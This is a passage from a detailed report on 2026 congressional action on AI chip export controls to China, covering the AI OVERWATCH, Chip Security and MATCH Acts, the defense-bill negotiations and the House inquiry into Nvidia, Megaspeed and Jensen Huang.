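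If the same company orders Blackwell chips, the BIS rule keeps the presumption of denial, though BIS could loosen its own rule for Blackwell as it did for the H200. The Meeks bill again requires a refusal. So does the amended AI OVERWATCH Act, which puts any chip with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more in the restricted tier. Case-by-case review under the BIS rule ends at the same figure, so for Blackwell the AI OVERWATCH Act mostly turns the administration's own policy into law.

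The June text gives the ban no end date, although news reports described it as a two-year ban. It bars BIS from changing the thresholds until 24 months after the administration submits its strategy, and even then the agencies that review licenses must approve the change by majority vote. The ban would therefore last at least two years, and longer if the strategy were late. The text also makes it harder for Nvidia to design another chip for China that falls just below the limit, as it did with the H20. A chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, would fall into the restricted tier at a processing performance of only 4,800, so a new chip just below 21,000 would still be restricted.

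### The January markup

The committee approved the amended bill on January 21 by 42 votes to 2. Two Republicans, Barr and Rich McCormick of Georgia, voted no, and a third, Darrell Issa of California, voted present. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* described the Blackwell ban as part of a bipartisan agreement. Meeks and Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove supported the bill after Mast added the ban, according to her office's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026).

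Meeks said he wished the bill "directly prohibited the sale of H200s," but said it would delay those sales and let Congress review them. He welcomed the restricted tier because it would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*). His own bill had no Republican support and could not get a markup without Mast's support, so he gave up little by accepting the compromise. In return, Democrats got a ban that the administration could not lift by rewriting a rule. Meeks, Kamlager-Dove and Sherman later cosponsored the bill, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

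The parties still disagreed about the H200. Republicans on the committee were more willing to limit Trump's future choices than to condemn one he had already made. Amo offered an amendment stating the sense of Congress that the chips were important and that selling them to China endangered national security. The amendment would not have stopped any sales, but the committee rejected it along party lines. Mast said the amendment would "disregard" the bill's security conditions. But when White House AI adviser David Sacks attacked the bill online, Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell China the H200, but "I advise the opposite."

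That helps explain why Mast said the administration had given "technical assistance" with the amended version, and why the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), said the bill would put important parts of the H200 rule into law. Sacks was not persuaded and endorsed a post saying the bill "handicaps" Trump in dealing with China.

Issa objected to the bill's method, telling colleagues that it would make Congress a regulator and that "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted the congressional review to come at the start of an application so that it would not delay chip production. According to Lawfare's analysis of the bill, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the H200 rule's safeguards would not keep the chips from China's military and that the only sensible policy was to ban all AI chip exports to China. His argument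 supports the Meeks bill more than Mast's, which relies on certifications about how Chinese buyers will behave.

### The letter on chipmaking tools

Meeks and Mast agreed more readily on chipmaking equipment. On February 9 they wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and to Lutnick, asking them to press allies for tighter controls on it. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, lists six cosigners, including the Democrats Kamlager-Dove, Stanton and Johnny Olszewski of Maryland.

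China cannot yet make some of the most important tools and buys them from a few companies in allied countries. The controls on certain foreign-made tools applied only to named Chinese companies. In the letter, the members asked for countrywide controls on all the equipment and parts that China cannot produce. They noted that Dutch sales of advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, had doubled in 2023 and again in 2024. They wrote that allies should get "clear and reasonable deadlines," after which the United States should be ready to act alone, if necessary by prohibiting American components in tools bound for China.

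Their main argument for countrywide controls was that the United States can do very little to enforce limits on users once equipment is in China. American officials need Beijing's permission to inspect a site, may wait weeks or months for it, and travel with Chinese security escorts. Committee Democrats had made much the same argument against the H200 rule in January, when Mast was defending the rule's ban on military users. The letter was about tools, not chips, but inspectors checking on a chip in a Chinese data center would face the same obstacles, so Mast's signature on the letter makes his January defense less convincing.

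### The Chip Security and MATCH Acts

The Chip Security Act, which Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require stronger measures against smuggling, including ways to verify where exported chips are. One of its original cosponsors was Bill Foster of Illinois, a Democrat from outside the committee. The committee took up the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China.

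The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, so no committee Democrat opposed it. (Bloomberg's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the bill's action history, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, also gives the recorded tally.)

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) took up the demands of the February letter. Its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner of Washington, was one of the Republicans who had signed the letter. Mast said that without the tools the bill restricts, China "can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). BillTrack50 lists committee Democrats Castro, Jackson and Sherman among the bill's sponsors, but not Meeks.

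The committee approved the MATCH Act on April 22 by 36 votes to 8. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) gives the totals without names, so Meeks's vote is unknown. Two other votes that day split 25 to 19, apparently along party lines. If so, and if the same members voted on the MATCH Act, at least 11 of the 19 Democrats supported it, since only eight members voted against it.

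### The April markup

The MATCH Act was one of 22 measures the committee approved that day, most of them about export controls. Democrats had written six:

| Sponsor | Purpose | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Meeks | Review license applications within 90 days | 44–0 |
| Kamlager-Dove | Station more export control officers abroad | 41–3 |
| Amo | Help companies comply with ECRA | 39–5 |
| Crow | Modernize BIS computer systems | 39–5 |
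| Stanton | Report on how well chip controls on China work | 43–0 |
| Johnson | Add diplomatic duties before certain technology conferences | 41–2 |

Several of these bills addressed complaints Democrats had been making about enforcement. A bill by Kamlager-Dove and Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican, did too. It would let BIS hire 25 technical experts at competitive pay, Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* reported in January. It passed 42 to 2. Members of both parties could support giving BIS more expertise without deciding what it should allow Nvidia to sell.

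Meeks was less happy with some of the other bills. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, he complained that the committee had not heard from Kessler, industry or technical experts before voting on complex measures. He said Congress "should not be legislating sweeping or overly detailed technological requirements," because it had created BIS to draw on the expertise of four agencies. He also said American companies were losing sales and jobs because of record backlogs at the bureau.

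This was close to Issa's objection in January, and it is hard to reconcile with Meeks's support for a bill full of processing thresholds. His own December bill set no new thresholds but would have stopped BIS from changing its existing ones for two years. Meeks had defended the bureau's judgment since 2023 and still preferred to leave technical rules to it, but he no longer trusted the administration to use that discretion on China's access to the most advanced chips.

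One of the 25-to-19 votes was on a bill by Indiana Republican Jim Baird that would let the State, Defense and Energy Departments propose export rules to a senior review board. The other defeated Stanton's amendment to his own bill. In *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*, the House Select Committee on China nevertheless thanked both Mast and Meeks for advancing the package.

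### Into the defense bill

Committee approval does not guarantee a vote in the full House. In January, Majority Leader Steve Scalise had not taken a position on the AI OVERWATCH Act, so supporters turned to the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. But negotiators can remove measures from the NDAA, and in late 2025 they dropped the GAIN AI Act from the previous year's version after Nvidia opposed it. That act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China.

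Mast submitted his bill as a House NDAA amendment in June. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives) contained the Chip Security Act, and a similar proposal from Baumgartner (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contained the MATCH Act.

The breakthrough came in the Senate, where Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Warren were pushing for all three bills. On July 14, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) announced that the Senate's defense bill would include his version of the act. *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), a reposted news report, said the Chip Security and MATCH Acts would be in the same package of amendments, and that the Blackwell ban had been shortened from two years to 18 months. A Chinese embassy spokesman warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026,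 *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The Senate version also seems to require less of BIS before an H200 sale. According to Banks's summary, the Commerce Department would certify that exports do not undermine American supply, break existing rules on users or give unauthorized parties remote access. Mast's text required BIS to certify that the buyer has not supported and will not support China's military or surveillance, which is much harder to certify for a large Chinese technology company.

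The last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on December 3, after revelations about Nvidia chips in China had brought the bills new support. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, described the agreed terms:

- Nvidia and other companies could not sell Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
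- The AI OVERWATCH Act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers.
- The Commerce Department would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- Allies would have 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking tools. Companies such as the Dutch firm ASML could still service restricted tools in China with American permission, where an earlier draft had banned it.

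The defense package had not yet become law, and congressional leaders expected to release it in full within days. Licensed sales of the H200 would remain legal, so Meeks's main request from December 2025 was still unmet. The Blackwell ban may also change little in the short run, because Trump said in November that he might allow those sales in two or three years, once newer chips had replaced Blackwell (EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026)). An 18-month ban could have expired by then.

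### The AI diplomacy letter

While the defense bill was pending, many of the same Democrats asked the administration to talk to China about AI. On September 18, Meeks, Ami Bera of California, Sara Jacobs and 26 other Democrats wrote to Rubio and Bessent ahead of a US-China meeting the following week. They argued that AI could help someone create a deadly pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and that the two countries with the most capable systems had no reliable way to warn each other.

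House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four goals for the AI talks with China: setting shared safety standards and red lines, opening a permanent channel for AI emergencies, addressing the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and bringing American and Chinese safety researchers together.

The announcement does not mention chips or export controls. The closest it comes is the request about third parties, which concerns AI capability in general. The Democrats also did not offer looser controls in return for Beijing's cooperation. Eight of the signers, including Kamlager-Dove, Amo and Sherman, had joined Meeks in introducing his bill nine months earlier. They evidently thought Washington could negotiate with China over the dangers of AI while refusing to sell it the best chips. The letter's published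 arguments do not address whether Beijing would accept talks on those terms.

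## The inquiry into Nvidia's chips in China, November and December 2026

In November 2026, committee Democrats turned from chips BIS had licensed for China to chips that may have gone there illegally. They focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates data centers and was an Nvidia partner. The inquiry soon extended to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his dealings with Trump.

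### The Megaspeed case

US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). In May 2025 the department's investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June they inspected the company on site with Singaporean authorities and interviewed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

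Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The article reported that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia were known as of November 11. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

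It is unclear when Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed. US authorities put the date at June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), but Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that he ordered a block on sales in October. Sales may have ended months before the formal block. If they continued until October, Nvidia was still supplying Megaspeed after investigators had asked for its records.

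### Huang's resignation and reinstatement

Huang resigned on November 12, after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US authorities suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, and China has denied that she is a spy. Meeks was concerned that the relationship might have influenced what Huang told Trump about export controls.

On November 22, Trump wrote on social media that he hoped Nvidia would take Huang back. The board unanimously reinstated him the next day. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reported that the directors had received input from senior US officials and were satisfied with Huang's "candor and ability to lead." Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that the government had no evidence Huang had broken the law and that bringing him back posed no risk to national security.

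White House communications director Steven Cheung said Trump was "totally involved" in Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's CEO. Administration officials had spent a weekend planning the return and had offered Nvidia assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Nvidia said it would continue an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. It had also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and was looking for a chief compliance officer.

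### The records request and the license data

On November 19, while Huang was out of office, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks wrote to Lutnick about Nvidia's contact with the Megaspeed investigators. A Commerce official had told Reuters that Nvidia approached the investigators directly in August 2025 and asked one of them for a meeting. The company told them that Kessler, the head of BIS, had said it could talk to them. The two Democrats asked whether the department had let a company "financially and personally linked to the Trump administration" interfere with enforcement. They asked for answers and documents by December 1.

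BIS replied that it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book." Nvidia said that, as an American company, it consults department officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance. Much contact between exporters and BIS fits that description, but Nvidia's statement doesn't explain why the company needed to meet the people investigating one of its customers.

Mast released his license data the same day. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. Mast also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

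Meeks had warned in 2023 that licensing totals can mislead without context, and that applies to these totals. BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips requested, but the announcement does not break down the rest into chips refused and chips still under review. Approved chips may also never ship. Kessler had said in July that shipments were very few compared with licenses.

Even so, the data gave the public a view of the kind of information that Meeks and Warren had received in March and could not discuss. The names of the buyers support Meeks's doubt in January that the administration would pick the right customers. (The Pentagon identified Alibaba only in June 2026, so BIS may have approved some of its orders before then.)

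### The letter to Trump

On November 24, the day after Huang's reinstatement, Meeks wrote to President Trump with three other ranking members, Frank Pallone of Energy and Commerce, Jamie Raskin of Judiciary and Robert Garcia of Oversight. They asked when Trump first learned of evidence that Huang was in a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, who told him, and what he did to limit the risk. They also asked whether anyone was investigating the relationship or Huang's lobbying of the administration.

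Their case rested on press reports that Trump had been warned before the relationship became public and had still invited Huang to fly with him to China on Air Force One. According to the committee Democrats' *House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA* (2026), Trump first denied hearing in May about the security risks, then said they "could have been mentioned" but had made little impact on him. The second answer withdrew his denial without confirming the reports.

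The four also requested all communications between the White House or senior officials and Nvidia's board from November 12 to November 23. Those dates cover the reinstatement but not the months in 2025 when Huang lobbied for the H200.

### The interview with Huang

Republicans and Democrats questioned Huang together on December 1. He testified under oath, behind closed doors, before the chairmen and ranking members of both the Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Ro Khanna of California was by then the select committee's top Democrat. Republicans said Huang had 27 days to prepare, which suggests that the plan to interview him predated both Democratic letters.

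Meeks and the Republicans each published an account that day, and the chairmen released the transcript on December 4. The accounts differ on what Huang conceded about smuggling. Meeks said that Huang "admitted under oath" that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026).

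According to the narrower Republican version, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang had seen reports of chip smuggling, did not deny that it had occurred and called it a "complex problem." He would not say whether he stood by his 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) cautioned that the diverted chips Huang acknowledged were not necessarily Nvidia's.

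In both versions, Huang gives up his earlier denial but concedes nothing about Megaspeed. He said in a written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had not diverted chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026). Separate evidence that smugglers have moved Nvidia chips to China comes from a case involving H100s and H200s that the Justice Department had announced a year earlier.

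The Republicans also softened one of their claims. On December 1, they wrote that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to Jensen Huang's devices in China at least once. Their guide to the transcript, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), says only that she "could have had access."

Huang's lack of answers was a problem for both parties. By the Republicans' count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. He could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. He said he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on Blackwell chips. He thought selling Blackwells to China would be good for America, while Meeks and Mast both supported a ban on those sales.

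Meeks asked whether anyone had used Huang to influence US policy. Mollman (2026) reported his answers from the transcript in *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*. Huang said he had direct contact with senior Chinese officials, but denied that they had asked him to oppose tighter controls or to lobby Trump for H200 or Blackwell sales. Asked whether Alice Huang had made such requests, he said, "Absolutely not, sir." He also denied telling her about his conversations with Trump. Huang, an interested witness, made these denials under oath, and neither party's account contradicts them.

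### The interview with Teter

Huang repeatedly told the committees that Teter was responsible for export compliance, checks on customers and contact with the government. Teter testified the next day. According to Meeks, Teter described compliance as the job of "a group of people" and did not know of any checks on H200s after they were shipped to China. Kessler had told the committee in July that BIS made inspections a condition of sale. As Nvidia's senior lawyer, Teter would probably know if the company had inspected the chips, though his answer doesn't prove that no one did.

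The most important new information about the H200 came from the Republicans. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Kessler sent Teter proposed national security conditions for the sales around early 2026. Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, and combined their edits. At Kessler's request, he presented the companies' position on a call with several US agencies.

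Republicans' summary, that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, goes further than the testimony they describe, which does not show whether BIS accepted any of the edits. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but these conditions were meant to protect the United States from misuse of the chips by those same buyers.

Teter also confirmed part of what Kamlager-Dove and Meeks had asked Lutnick about. He learned in 2025 that Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives had met with Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer and discussed a Singaporean investigation into her. He understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on." He spoke to Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

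That answer suggests that the investigators did not give way, so the testimony is evidence that Nvidia sought information with Kessler's help, but not that the company changed the course of the inquiry. Teter was asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang, and he said one "must consider the possibility."

Teter also supported the Democrats on the 15 percent of H20 revenue that the White House had said it would take. According to *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026), which drew on the transcript that the chairmen released on December 7, Teter said Nvidia had refused to pay because there was "no regulation, no statute" behind the demand. He cited ECRA's ban on license fees, as Kamlager-Dove had in 2025, and the Constitution's ban on export taxes. He said Nvidia had shipped few H20s under the arrangement and paid nothing on them.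 Kamlager-Dove's bill to refund such fees would therefore have returned nothing to Nvidia for the H20.

### The White House's role

Mast and Moolenaar said Huang had shown "willful blindness" to his role in national security. A week and a half earlier, the four ranking Democrats had used the same words about Trump. In their summaries of the two interviews, the Republicans criticize Nvidia at length and report Kessler's part in the H200 conditions, but do not mention Trump's part in Huang's return or Nvidia's gift to Trump's ballroom project. Meeks devoted most of his statement to the administration.

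He said that officials had solicited money from Nvidia for the White House ballroom and that Nvidia gave it shortly before Trump allowed the H200 sales. In the private interview, Huang confirmed that the White House had asked. He did not know who made the request, but he said of Trump that "it wasn't him" and that, to his knowledge, it wasn't Lutnick. At the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on December 3, Huang confirmed that Nvidia had given $25 million.

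Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) dates the request to October 2025, two months before the H200 decision, and reports that Nvidia asked not to be named as a donor. The timing justifies Meeks's questions but does not show that the gift bought the decision. The article also says that Trump then first asked for 50 percent of Nvidia's China sales, which would be odd if he were returning a favor, although he settled for half of that.

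Written evidence may be scarce. Huang told the committees that he routinely deletes messages and that he could not recall whether he had deleted any with Trump or Lutnick. Meeks inferred that the deleted texts "likely" included some with the president. Huang said he rarely texted Trump, never emailed him and usually took his calls alone. According to Meeks, Huang promised to keep his messages with senior officials from now on.

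Meeks also said the White House had given Huang guidance on his testimony, including a reminder to be "thoughtful," and called this a "thinly veiled attempt" to keep him from speaking freely. The word "thoughtful" alone is weak evidence of pressure, but Teter testified that his lawyers had received a White House instruction about executive privilege, which lets a president keep some internal communications confidential. He said that he had not read it, that he knew of no authority the White House had to instruct him, and that it had not limited his answers.

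Finally, Meeks challenged Trump's statement that a thorough investigation had cleared Huang. He said Huang had confirmed that no one from the administration ever contacted him or Nvidia's staff. That claim can only apply to an investigation of Huang himself, since Commerce had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in 2025. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on November 30 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, which doesn't show whether it had looked for any. Trump told Fox News on December 4 that he saw nothing criminal in the Senate testimony, but that Huang had "perhaps" deserved the rough questioning from both parties.

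Some Republicans are also pressing the administration, mainly by focusing on Lutnick. CBS News reported that he and a senior Commerce official had repeatedly blocked scrutiny of foreign companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick called the report "fake news." He is due to testify before the Republican-majority Senate Banking Committee on December 17, and the committee has authorized its chairman to subpoena him if he does not appear. Khanna has called for Lutnick's impeachment, but Meeks did not in his statement on the Huang interview.

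### Meeks's plans for 2027

Democrats won the House in the November elections and will take over its committees in January. ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026), published on December 6, called Meeks the "incoming" chairman and reported that he had vowed to continue the Nvidia inquiry. No record has turned up of the formal vote by House Democrats on their committee chairs, so his return to the post is expected rather than confirmed.

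Meeks has said that Huang and Teter will face more questions in 2027, and that Huang agreed to come back and make other Nvidia employees available. He wants to know how Nvidia's compliance process worked, and what the company discussed with the administration and when. He also wants the administration to explain why it did not tell Nvidia about its security concerns, "carefully vet and reject" H200 applications or adopt new rules against smuggling. BIS would dispute the claim about H200 applications, since Kessler has said it refused some orders.

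Meeks has announced no timetable or scope for the new sessions. As chairman he could schedule hearings himself, and a Democratic majority could issue subpoenas. Democrats had neither power when the letters went to Lutnick and Trump.
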